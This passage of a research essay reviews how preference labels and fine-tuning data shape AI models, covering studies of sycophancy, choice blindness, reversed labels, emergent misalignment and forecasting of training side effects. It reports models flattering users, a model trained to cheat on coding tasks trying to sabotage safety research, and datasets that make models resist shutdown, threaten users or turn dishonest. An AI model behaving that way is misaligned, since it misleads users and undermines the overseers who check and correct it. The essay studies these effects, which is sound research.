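
The overall gaps are small, and ties were the most common result in each dataset. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' preference for agreement is weak and mostly appears where agreement is appropriate. This fits Community Alignment well and HH-RLHF fairly well, but not Chatbot Arena, where the largest gap among the categories they list is for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Its visitors tended to prefer agreement in some cases where the user needed correcting.

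Experiments also suggest that many people like some flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9% higher. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

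But people may not want more flattery than they already get. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that participants who didn't know which model they were using did not prefer a more sycophantic version of an ordinary chatbot. Raters may enjoy being understood without wanting a model to endorse false claims.

### Flattery that few raters sought

A dataset can teach a model to endorse false claims even if its raters prefer the truth. Suppose users are right in 90% of conversations, and raters choose the accurate answer 80% of the time, whether it agrees with the user or corrects her. The agreeing answer then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of comparisons. A reward model that couldn't tell true claims from false ones would give the agreeing answer a 74% chance of winning even when the user is wrong.

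Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the possibility that raters reward agreement for good reasons while the reward model learns a broader association between agreement and reward. They studied only the labels and didn't train a model on them, so they don't show how often this happens.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, add that raters may share the user's misconception and pick the agreeing answer because they think it is correct, not to flatter the user. If this is common, the preference for agreement should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. Chatbot Arena fits that prediction. Community Alignment doesn't, because its annotators also started the conversations they rated, yet their preference for agreement was the smallest of the three datasets.

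Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions with known answers, adding a user's false suggestion to each question. For each prompt, they generated and scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had a higher average score for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Having a model write several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one increased agreement with the user on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

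Like the reinforcement learning stage, this selection can make a model's occasional flattery much more common. But for most of the prompts, the reward models favored correction, so it would make the model more truthful.

Reward models can also exaggerate what raters prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that these models favor length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy in ways that don't match human judgments. A rater who correctly predicted other raters' choices could still underestimate how much the reward model would favor these features.

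### Defending a choice they didn't make

In Community Alignment, people explained their own choices. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly swap a person's choice for the option she rejected and see whether she notices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried this with preference labels. Each of 50 online participants compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of the choices, Wu asked the participant to justify her selection but showed her the answer she had rejected.

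Participants reported only 9% of the 200 swaps. In one swap, a participant had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's name with the planet Venus. The page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate."

The written justifications give a more complicated picture.

| Justification after a swap | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
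| Reported the swap | 9.0% |
| Described the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped answer | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

Two-thirds of the justifications that weren't vague either reported the swap or reflected the original choice. Many participants apparently remembered something about what they had preferred, even though they didn't object. AI models first sorted the justifications, and Wu checked the results manually.

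Unlike most annotators, the experiment's participants didn't see the two answers side by side and had to justify their choices in writing, and these differences could matter. The finding suggests that if software recorded a label backward, asking the annotator to explain it would be an unreliable way to catch the error. It doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because participants made their real choices before Wu swapped the answers.

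### What reversed labels do to a reward model

Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of its labels. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved a small model's average score gap between chosen and rejected answers, while a larger model's gap halved at about 33%. Accuracy, the measure developers usually check, changed much less. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5.

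The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain the difference. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39. If 30% of the labels are reversed at random, 62% of them still favor A, so the reward model still scores A higher, but the gap falls to 0.49.

Errors in close calls did more damage than errors in clear ones. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what both models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. People also change their minds most on close calls. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same answer in 68% of them. Slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the strong ones to test their models.

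### Labels without settled preferences

An unstable label may not reflect a lasting preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check whether labels reflect lasting preferences before deciding how to combine the labels. They distinguish genuine preferences from judgments people construct on the spot, answers from people who have no opinion, and errors caused by the task.

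One reanalysis covered two datasets in which annotators gave scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, the same person's scores for two very similar items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. In PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful prompts, the figure was 36%. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and 0, apparently because of the wording.

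The researchers examined 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had given clearly different scores to exactly the same exchange. They attributed 25 to the lack of a real opinion and 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. These counts describe only inconsistent scores, not labels in general. Scoring a greeting out of 100 is also an odd task, and an annotator might be consistent when comparing a good greeting with a bad one.

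Inconsistent annotators also gave lower harm scores in PluriHarms, by an average of 13 points. Removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data instead of averaging out, but they leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model. However, part of the 13-point difference could arise because someone who scores every dangerous prompt 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

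Some instability probably comes from how people read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators often didn't finish the answer they rejected, and were more likely to reread the one they chose. This is a sensible way to save time, but a reward model trains on both answers in full. If the rejected answer ends with a useful warning the annotator never read, her label still counts against the warning.

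### Could someone who misses a reversed label foresee its effect?

If an annotator defends the answer she rejected, she may not know which qualities decided her choice. She would then struggle to predict even the direction of her label's effect, since reversing the label pushes the reward model the opposite way. Wu's results give reason to worry about this, particularly when the choice is close.

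The best reply is that people often notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between photographs and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps immediately. After learning about the swaps, they reviewed all the pairs and tried to pick out the swapped ones. Counting both occasions, they identified 92.1% of the swaps and wrongly picked an average of fewer than one other pair each.

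Participants' pupils also widened when they saw a swapped photograph, even in trials where they hadn't objected. Nine of the ten participants who never reported a swap during the experiment said they had thought the swaps were part of it. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, an earlier experiment with faces, also suggests that people notice some swaps without immediately reporting them. Participants reported only 16.9% of swaps immediately, but 75% of participants reported a manipulation at some point.

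Photographs are probably easier to remember than paragraphs of text, so these detection rates may not apply to chatbot answers. Wu argues that silent detection makes no difference to developers, because an annotator who notices an error but doesn't report it leaves the same bad label in the data. That is true of the data, but silent detection still matters for whether raters can predict what their labels will do, because an annotator who notices a swap still knows what she preferred. A developer could help her by adding a button for reporting mistakes.

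A rater also doesn't need to remember each label to predict what a model will learn from a whole dataset. People who can't recall a particular choice may still know that they like headings and dislike refusals. Group preferences can be stable even when individual ones aren't. In MultiPref, the two sets of expert labels never differed by more than 0.02 in the strength of any trait, and neither did the two non-expert sets.

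This kind of prediction works best for qualities that raters can see and that mean the same thing in every pair. It would have helped with bulleted lists, but much less with sustainability, where raters would have had to compare many pairs to see the pattern. Some datasets have effects that nobody could detect by reading the examples one at a time.

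## Forecasting a trained model from its training data

An annotator sees only the examples she labels, which are usually a small part of the dataset. Someone who could read the whole dataset should be better able to predict what a model will learn from it. If even that person often fails, we shouldn't expect the annotator to succeed.

Researchers have tested such predictions mostly with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Its effects are probably easier to forecast than those of training on preference pairs, because the forecaster can see the text the model will imitate. With a preference pair, the forecaster also has to work out which differences between the two answers the model will learn from.

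### From insecure code to broad misbehavior

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, the model listed leading Nazis and gave detailed reasons for each. The researchers used the term emergent misalignment for this effect, in which training on a narrow flaw makes a model misbehave broadly.

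Before publishing, the researchers asked people to predict the result without saying that they had already found it. These people did not expect it, and Evans knows of no theory that had predicted it. A later study, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, says they were experts and found the result highly unexpected. Evans calls the exercise "a little survey," so it is better evidence that the result surprised some specialists than of how many would have failed to predict it.

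Anyone reading the dataset could have predicted the direction of the change, toward more insecure code, but its scope was a surprise. Evans suggests that training changes the general character of the assistant that the model portrays. An assistant that is malicious only when it writes Python would be a very strange character, and probably doesn't appear in the model's pretraining data. A broadly malicious assistant also fits the examples and is a more familiar character. Evans doesn't consider this a full explanation.

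The misalignment depended on small differences in the examples. It disappeared when the researchers used secure code instead, and mostly disappeared when they kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it, for example for a computer security class. Someone who read only the code could not have told which of the two insecure datasets was dangerous.

The effect also occurs when models learn from rewards instead of by imitation. Evans describes a follow-up by researchers at Anthropic in which a model learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on coding tasks and then developed bad behaviors unrelated to coding. When the researchers had it help with their safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. The rewards came from task scores, not human raters, but a rater who approved a program without noticing that it cheated would reward the same behavior.

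### How often does this happen?

Emergent misalignment seems to be less common than the first results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected for showing interesting behavior. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure code and on insecure code. They then had the models complete 240 sentences, one of which began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would." After training on secure code, one model finished it with "end the friendship." After training on insecure code, the same model described tracking the person down and shooting them.

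The researchers trained each model twice with different random seeds, which control the chance elements of training. Only two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned in both runs. Three others did so in only one run. In all three, alignment fell on average in both runs, so chance seems to have affected the size of the change more than its direction. Because the training data was the same each time, nobody could have used it to predict the difference between runs.

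The effect also depended on how long training lasted, which raters don't decide and would rarely know. In one run, the model had learned 93% of the coding task after eight of 40 steps with no significant loss of alignment, and became misaligned only later. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while preserving at least 90% of what the model learned about the task.

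Some reported cases of emergent misalignment may be measurement errors. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a small model that seemed to become misaligned after training on several harmless real-world datasets. When the researchers read its answers, they found that the usual evaluation counted some as emergent misalignment that didn't fit the definition.

Still, the trend with size is a reason to take the effect seriously. Larger models were significantly more susceptible in Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, and *Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025) reports a stronger effect in GPT-4.1 than in the older GPT-4o. Other narrow datasets have made weaker models misbehave too.

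### Researchers try to guess the side effect

Now that researchers know narrow data can have broad effects, they might be better at predicting new cases. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 25 machine learning researchers and 64 datasets of about 150 example answers each. Every dataset made a small language model more likely to show at least one of eight behaviors, such as acting distressed, threatening the user or resisting shutdown.

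These cases were hard because the team had searched for ordinary-looking data with effects that were difficult to guess. One dataset consisted of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it apologized repeatedly when criticized.

Each participant read eight of the datasets and guessed which behavior each one encouraged. They saw ten examples at first and could open the rest. Four people failed an attention check, which left 21 participants and 168 guesses. The participants guessed correctly 63% of the time.

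Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets encouraged several of the behaviors and Ye and colleagues accepted any of them as correct. About two-thirds of the datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so predicting that every time, without looking at the examples, would have scored about 67%, slightly more than the participating researchers did. When the team counted only the behavior it had designed each dataset to produce, participants scored 21%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

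Participants had some sense of how little they knew. They were right more often when they were more confident, and they described most of their answers as educated guesses. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and opened extra examples in only 35% of cases, so more careful reading might have improved their predictions.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was right 86% of the time on the same datasets. It picked the intended behavior in 57% of cases, which suggests that the examples contained clues that most of the researchers missed. Most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown."

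The clues also seem to be mostly in the data rather than specific to one model. The team trained five other models on its full collection of 6,575 datasets, and 72% of the datasets had the intended effect on all five. The figure was 53% for datasets whose effects three AI models had all failed to guess. However, many of the effects were small, and some disappeared when the team repeated the training.

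Real training data can have such effects too. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset meant to teach business skills to its model Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest.

### Small pushes that add up

Even careful reading can't help raters predict a change in a model's behavior if the preference pairs contain no hint of it. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) showed that subsets selected from ordinary preference datasets can cause such changes.

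One subset of the pairs made a model reply in a foreign language, although all the pairs were in English. Others made models show a fondness for a particular animal or adopt the persona of an evil ruler. The researchers only chose which existing pairs to keep, and they removed any directly related to the behavior they wanted.

This happens because a typical pair correlates very slightly with many behaviors unrelated to its content. Suppose 5,000 pairs each push a model one very small unit toward replying in Spanish, and another 5,000 each push it one unit away. If a developer trains on all 10,000, the pushes cancel out. If the developer trains only on the pairs that push toward Spanish, they add up to 5,000 units, although no pair has a stronger effect than before. A person reading any of these pairs would see only two answers in English.

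Syla and Li's (2026) lecture notes, also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, stress that inspecting single examples can therefore be misleading. They also argue that such data probably brings out tendencies a model already had rather than giving it new information. The same subset can affect models from different families, which suggests that those models represent text in similar ways.

A rater whose pair ended up in one of these subsets could have judged it perfectly. The effect came from which pairs someone else chose after she had finished. In the citation-and-flattery example, a second pair canceled the accidental lesson of the first. A varied dataset offers the same protection only if nobody filters out the pairs that would have canceled the effect. Developers often filter preference data, but Aden-Ali and colleagues chose their subsets deliberately, so their results don't show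 how often ordinary filtering has such effects by accident.

Software can sometimes detect things in training data that a person reading it would miss. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for a written instruction that would lead a model to produce the answers in a dataset. They first tried this on lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to love a certain animal. In 18 of 20 attempts, the instruction they recovered named the animal. The method also reliably identified the hidden behavior in subsets of real preference data.

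The method sometimes named an animal even though training on the numbers had not given a model any preference for that animal. It can therefore show what a dataset might teach, but not whether a particular model will learn it.

The AI company Goodfire has come closest to forecasting the effect of preference labels. Its *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that the company can accurately predict from a preference dataset, before training, which behaviors reinforcement learning will amplify or suppress, and can trace those behaviors to the data responsible. Like the software that describes a dataset's features in words, this method needs the whole dataset, which raters don't have.

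### Five thousand questions for AI forecasters

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, though only AI systems took it. They trained 17 language models on some or all of 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking, before and after training. This produced more than 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset would increase a given kind of misbehavior.

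The datasets consisted of example answers, not preference labels. Ten each contained one type of flaw in one field, such as sycophantic business advice. Six contained accurate answers about subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 came from two collections of real training data, and the researchers had mixed flawed answers into ten of these.

To measure each kind of misbehavior, the researchers asked a model 200 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each, and counted how often it chose the one bad answer. In one question, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the bad answer praises their instinct. The researchers recorded an increase only if bad answers became significantly more common, and by more than harmless training data would have caused in the same model. Multiple-choice answers are a proxy for real behavior, since a model might pick the flattering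 answer on a test but not flatter anyone in conversation.

For the final test, Chen and colleagues set aside the five most capable models and nine of the datasets. Forecasters that needed training learned from the 12 weaker models and other datasets. This imitates the situation of a developer who wants to know how a new, stronger model will respond to new data. The researchers had trained models for only 27 of the 45 possible combinations of test model and test dataset, which left 426 questions. The misbehavior had increased in 95 of them.

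The main score was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a forecaster gives a higher number to a randomly chosen case where the misbehavior increased than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The misbehavior increased in 95 cases and didn't in the other 331.

Frontier AI models did poorly when the researchers simply described the case, showed them 100 training examples and asked for a probability. They scored between 0.48 and 0.65, so the best, Claude Opus 4.6, ranked only about 20,500 of the comparisons correctly. When the test models forecast how training would affect them, they scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing.

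GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86% in Ye and colleagues' study but only 48.8% on a version of Chen and colleagues' test where guessing would score 50%. Ye and colleagues' task was easier in that the forecaster knew each dataset encouraged at least one of eight behaviors and only had to name one. Chen and colleagues asked about a particular misbehavior that might not have changed at all, so the forecaster had to judge whether any effect would be large enough to count.

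### Four signals

Chen and colleagues got much better forecasts by measuring four signals separately and combining them with logistic regression, which gives each signal a weight and turns the weighted total into a probability. They fitted the weights to results from the weaker models.

| Signal | What it measures | AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How often this misbehavior increased when weaker models trained on other datasets | 0.655 |
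| Coherence | How consistently the dataset pushes toward this misbehavior | 0.802 |
| Spillover | The dataset's highest coherence score for any misbehavior | 0.809 |
| Starting rate | How often the model chose the bad answers before training | 0.782 |

AI readers produced the coherence scores. One sampled 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and wrote a short report, and another used that report to score the dataset for each misbehavior. The spillover signal reflects emergent misalignment, in which data that pushes a model strongly toward one kind of misbehavior tends to increase others as well.

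The combined forecaster scored 0.801, ranking about 25,200 of the comparisons correctly. The figures in the table come from a slightly different version that scored 0.797 with all four signals. Removing either coherence or spillover made little difference because the two are nearly duplicates. Removing both left the forecaster with no information from the dataset, and its score fell to 0.736.

Much of the forecaster's success therefore came from the base rate, which is how often each kind of misbehavior increases regardless of the dataset. The base rate alone scored 0.713, better than any frontier model that the researchers prompted directly. But its forecast for a given misbehavior is the same for every dataset, so a developer can't use it to decide which dataset to avoid. When Chen and colleagues compared only cases involving the same misbehavior, the base rate scored exactly 0.5, while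 the full forecaster scored 0.792.

The combined forecaster's probabilities were also fairly accurate. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an increase as 1 and no increase as 0, so lower is better. The combined forecaster scored 0.134, while forecasting 22% every time would have scored about 0.173. Given the same four signals, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked cases almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its probabilities were less accurate than a constant 22% forecast, with a Brier score of 0.206.

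### What can be forecast, and with what help

The direction of a change is fairly easy to predict when the data openly shows the behavior. In GPT-4.1, each of the ten flawed datasets had its strongest effect on the misbehavior it contained. Someone reading the sycophantic business advice could have correctly predicted more sycophancy without any special software.

Training on the ten datasets also increased other kinds of misbehavior, and human readers have been bad at predicting such wider effects. Reading more of the data may not be the best way to improve forecasts. Chen and colleagues found that two frontier models forecast no better after seeing 200 or 350 training examples than after seeing 100. Results from earlier experiments helped much more. When three frontier models could see how weaker models had changed after training on the same data, their AUROC rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76.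 Most of the improvement came from the first such result.

A developer can learn a good deal from a trial run on a small model, but a rater cannot run one. Trial runs can also give false reassurance. A developer who trained one of Schreiber and Goldstein's smaller models on the insecure code would probably have seen no misalignment, then found it in a model with more than 200 billion parameters.

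Predicting the size of an effect is even harder, and Chen and colleagues barely test this because they ask only whether misbehavior increased by more than a threshold. Their analysis suggests that up to 40% of the variation in outcomes came from how particular models responded to particular datasets, although this figure includes random noise. The combined forecaster captures little of this variation because its only information about the model is the starting rate. The researchers describe the forecaster as mostly a way to estimate how hazardous a dataset is.

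Knowing that a dataset is hazardous isn't enough to identify the examples responsible. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to help choose 244 of 1,000 conversations to remove from a sample of real training data. Four models trained on the remaining conversations chose fewer bad answers than after training on the full sample, but the reductions were mostly tiny. For GPT-4.1, removing 244 conversations at random worked better. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the filtering made no clear difference. To predict what her own labels will do, an annotator needs a forecast about particular examples, and even a system that could sample the whole dataset did not provide a reliable one.

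## Trials of tools that show raters what their feedback does

If annotators can't predict what their labels will do to a model, software might be able to show them. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condensed more than 150 design recommendations into 18 guidelines. The sixteenth is that a product should immediately show users how their actions will affect its future behavior.

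To test the 18 guidelines, a group of 49 design practitioners looked for examples of each one in 20 popular products. They recorded 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one. One music service followed the sixteenth guideline by telling listeners, after each like or dislike, that they would get more or fewer recommendations of that kind. One participant reported that a social network broke it by giving no sign of what liking or unfollowing would do.

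Practitioners who inspect an interface can see whether it describes an effect, but not whether the effect occurs. The music service's message also gives only the direction of the change, not whether a like will bring more songs by the same artist, in the same genre or at the same tempo. Amershi and colleagues acknowledge that, in a product built on a complex model, it may be difficult to explain the consequences of users' actions while also learning from them. Explaining the effect of a chatbot's thumbs-up button may be impossible, since the company may not yet have decided how to use the rating.

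### Putting an inference into words

Wojtowicz and colleagues built a tool that gives more specific information than the music service's message. After each choice, it shows the person in plain language what the preference model would infer and lets her correct that inference.

A language model gives the tool a short list of qualities that might matter to people. For films, the model read 100 pairs of options and wrote five reasons for choosing each option. It then condensed the reasons into dimensions, such as emotional depth, humor and visual spectacle, and judged which of two films had more of each. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn those judgments into scores, then found the direction in the films' 4,096-number descriptions that best matched each set of scores.

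The preference model then learns only ten weights for each person instead of 4,096, so it can no longer treat every small difference between two films as a possible reason for the choice.

After someone chooses between two films, the tool picks the three dimensions on which the films differ most, relative to each dimension's usual range. It makes a statement about each, such as "You love emotional depth." Each statement uses one of five levels: love, like, are indifferent to, aren't into, and prefer to skip. In the experiments, one group of participants could keep or remove each statement, and another could change its level. A third group made choices without seeing any statements.

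### One film choice, worked through

Suppose a viewer picks *The Color Purple*, a drama, over *Meet the Spartans*, a parody. For simplicity, assume the films differ only in emotional depth, where the drama is 1 higher, and humor, where it is 1 lower. The tool infers that she loves emotional depth and prefers to skip humor. In fact, she enjoys comedies and rejected this one because its characters were thin.

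The tool chooses the weights θ that make this total as small as possible:

misfit + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖²

The misfit is large when the weights give a low probability to what she chose. The second term pulls all the weights toward zero. The third pulls them toward θ̄, a starting estimate (a prior) built from her edits, which her choices can shift. The number μ sets how much the edits count.

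To build the prior, the tool gives each statement a value that is positive for "love" and "like," zero for "indifferent" or a removed statement, and negative for the other two levels. The tool averages the values for each dimension over all the times it appeared, then rescales the prior to the same overall size as the estimate from the choices alone.

The table uses λ = 0.5, μ = 1, and values of 1 for "love" and 0.4 for "like." The last column is the chance that she would pick a film over an otherwise identical one with a humor score 1 lower.

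| What the viewer does with the humor statement | Weight on emotional depth | Weight on humor | Chance of picking the funnier film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sees it (choice only) | 0.52 | −0.52 | 37% |
| Removes it | 0.69 | −0.20 | 45% |
| Changes it to "like" | 0.68 | −0.04 | 49% |

In the last two rows, she also keeps the statement about emotional depth. Her edit shows which difference between the films mattered to her, which a single click could not. But removing the statement about humor doesn't remove the whole inference, because her choice remains in the data and still counts slightly against humor. Even after she has told the tool that she likes humor, it predicts that she would be slightly more likely to pick the less funny film.

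### How much the edits improved predictions

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and planned tests published beforehand. In one, 450 people decided which of two responses to a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch. Everyone made 20 choices. To measure accuracy, the researchers left out one choice, fitted the model to the rest, and checked whether it predicted the missing one.

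| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Learned dimensions vs. random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Keeping or removing statements vs. no edits | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Changing levels vs. no edits | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The random dimensions in the first row are a weak baseline. The researchers also tried principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which the options vary most but doesn't name them. It predicted about as well as the learned dimensions on films but less well on dilemmas. The gain on films may come mostly from using a few sensible dimensions, whether or not they have names. The names make editing possible and didn't reduce accuracy.

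The gains from editing depend on settings such as μ. The researchers calculated the figures in the table after the experiments, choosing the settings using data from some participants and testing them on others. With the settings the tool used during the experiments, keeping or removing statements added 1.8 points on dilemmas and 0.1 on films, while changing levels added 1.1 and 0.5. Only the 1.8-point gain was statistically significant. The larger figures in the table are a fair estimate of what a well-tuned tool could do, but a developer would need a pilot study to tune it, for which the researchers suggest about 50 people per new subject.

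The edits helped less as the model saw more choices, so a developer with plenty of labels from each person might gain little from them.

Real people also gained less than simulated ones. With the original settings, changing levels added 5.7 points on the dilemmas for simulated participants and 1.1 for real ones. The simulated participants knew their preferences exactly and made only occasional random slips. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that real people may consistently overstate or understate some preferences.

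### Liking a summary that predicts no better

At the end, participants compared two summaries of their preferences, one that used their edits and one based on their choices alone. On average, they preferred the edited summary in both experiments, and the preference was about twice as strong for films. They also rated the edited model's predictions as more accurate.

The participants who kept or removed statements about films had the same reaction, although their edits hadn't made the model measurably more accurate. They may have liked the description because it included their own corrections. The edited summary may also have been better in ways that 20 choices didn't reveal. Each person rated only one prediction from each model, on pairs chosen mainly because the models disagreed, so these ratings don't measure overall accuracy. Still, a developer shouldn't treat raters' approval of such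 a tool as evidence that it has improved the model.

The researchers also produced a list of 15 dimensions for chatbot answers but didn't test it with people. The list includes conciseness, structure, emotional resonance and sustainability. An annotator who rejected an answer about compostable plates could therefore have corrected the inference that she cares little about the environment, if the tool had shown it to her.

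The list doesn't include flattery or factual accuracy. This may be a weakness of the method, since it builds the list from reasons someone might give for choosing an answer, and few people would say they chose one because it flattered them. The 15 dimensions also captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with 14–17% for the other subjects. A reward model limited to these dimensions could learn flattery only through a related quality, such as emotional resonance, but it would have similar trouble learning accuracy.

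### Estimating what one label did

The film tool shows what a choice suggests about a person, but an annotator may want to know how her label changed a model trained on thousands of other labels too. A developer could find out by retraining the model without her label, but doing this for every label would take far too much computation. An influence function estimates the result without retraining, by calculating how the model would change if one label counted slightly more or less.

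The earlier example of 1,000 comparisons, in which raters chose the flattering answer 600 times, is simple enough to work out by hand. For one of those 600 labels,

change in the flattery weight ≈ (1/n) × pull ÷ stiffness.

The pull is how far the model's prediction was below 1, here 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The stiffness is how strongly the dataset as a whole resists a change in the weight, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. With n = 1,000 labels, this label raised the weight by about 0.0017, which raised flattery's chance of winning by about 0.04 percentage points. Without the label, the chance would be 59.96%, which matches the result of refitting the model without it.

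In a real reward model, the pull is a list with one number for each trainable parameter, and the stiffness is a table with a row and a column for each. The table is too large to compute, so Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, use an approximation. They also compress each label's list from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Preparing 100,000 labels takes about 11 hours. The developer can then estimate in about a minute and a half how all of them affected the model's performance on a set of test comparisons.

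The test comparisons determine which labels count as harmful. If the preferred answers in the test are concise, a label that taught the model to favor longer answers will look harmful. So an annotator who learns that her label was harmful has learned that it conflicts with the judgment of whoever chose the test.

### Finding biased labels

Min and colleagues tested the method on 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. In one version they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favor longer answers, and in another they reversed 4.17% to favor sycophantic ones. They then checked whether influence scores could pick out the reversed labels. A randomly chosen reversed label scored as more harmful than a randomly chosen unreversed one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy.

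At the same rate of false alarms, the method found more of the reversed labels than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, though newer models might do better. Influence functions also worked with as few as 50 test comparisons, but became much less accurate when those comparisons came from a different dataset.

The researchers then looked for errors in the original labels. People reviewed the 100 labels that seemed most harmful in the test for concise answers, along with 100 chosen at random. They judged 47 of the seemingly harmful labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of the random ones.

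A developer could save a lot of work by reviewing the flagged labels first. Sending the flags straight to annotators would be riskier. The reviewers judged 38 of the 100 flagged labels correct and another 15 ties, so an annotator who trusted every flag would change many good labels.

### Guiding a simulated labeler

Min and colleagues also use influence functions to guide a simulated non-expert labeler, Bob, toward the labeling strategy of a simulated expert, Alice.

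The two labelers, Alice and Bob, are simulated. Both use scores that real people had already given a set of answers for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each labeler weights the four scores differently and prefers the answer with the higher total. Alice labels 432 pairs of answers and Bob labels 8,218. The researchers train a reward model on Bob's labels, then use influence functions to find which of those labels help or hurt its predictions of Alice's choices. An algorithm then adjusts Bob's weights to fit the helpful labels better.

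Bob followed the guidance perfectly, but his labels improved much more than the reward model trained on them. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, while the model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%.

A real annotator would have to look at examples of her helpful and harmful labels, work out how the two differ, and change how she judges new answers. The researchers acknowledge that people are unlikely to use every influence score, and that experts and non-experts may disagree about how correct or wordy an answer is. They call for experiments with real labelers. The gap between real and simulated participants in the experiment on moral dilemmas is a good reason to expect smaller gains from people.

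Bob may also be unnecessary. If a developer already has scores for each quality and can estimate the expert's weights, it can relabel the pairs itself. Guidance would be more useful where the annotator sees something the developer has not measured.

### Training people to fit the formula

Another approach is to tell people, before they label anything, how the system will interpret their choices. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simple driving game. Players lose 1 point per move and gain 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. Participants learned these rules, then compared short stretches of driving.

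Suppose a car starts four moves from its goal, and each move loses a point while each coin earns one. On one path it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a score of −1. On the other it makes three moves toward the goal, for a score of −3. The usual formula for learning from such comparisons assumes that people prefer the path with the higher score so far, known as the partial return, which favors the first path. Another formula assumes that they prefer the path with less regret, meaning that it loses fewer points compared with the best possible play. The second path has no regret, while the first has a regret of 4, because collecting the coins and driving back takes six extra moves and earns two points. If someone picks the second path because it has less regret, but the system assumes she is comparing partial returns, it will learn the wrong thing from her choice.

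The researchers tried three ways of bringing people's choices closer to one formula or the other.

| Intervention | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
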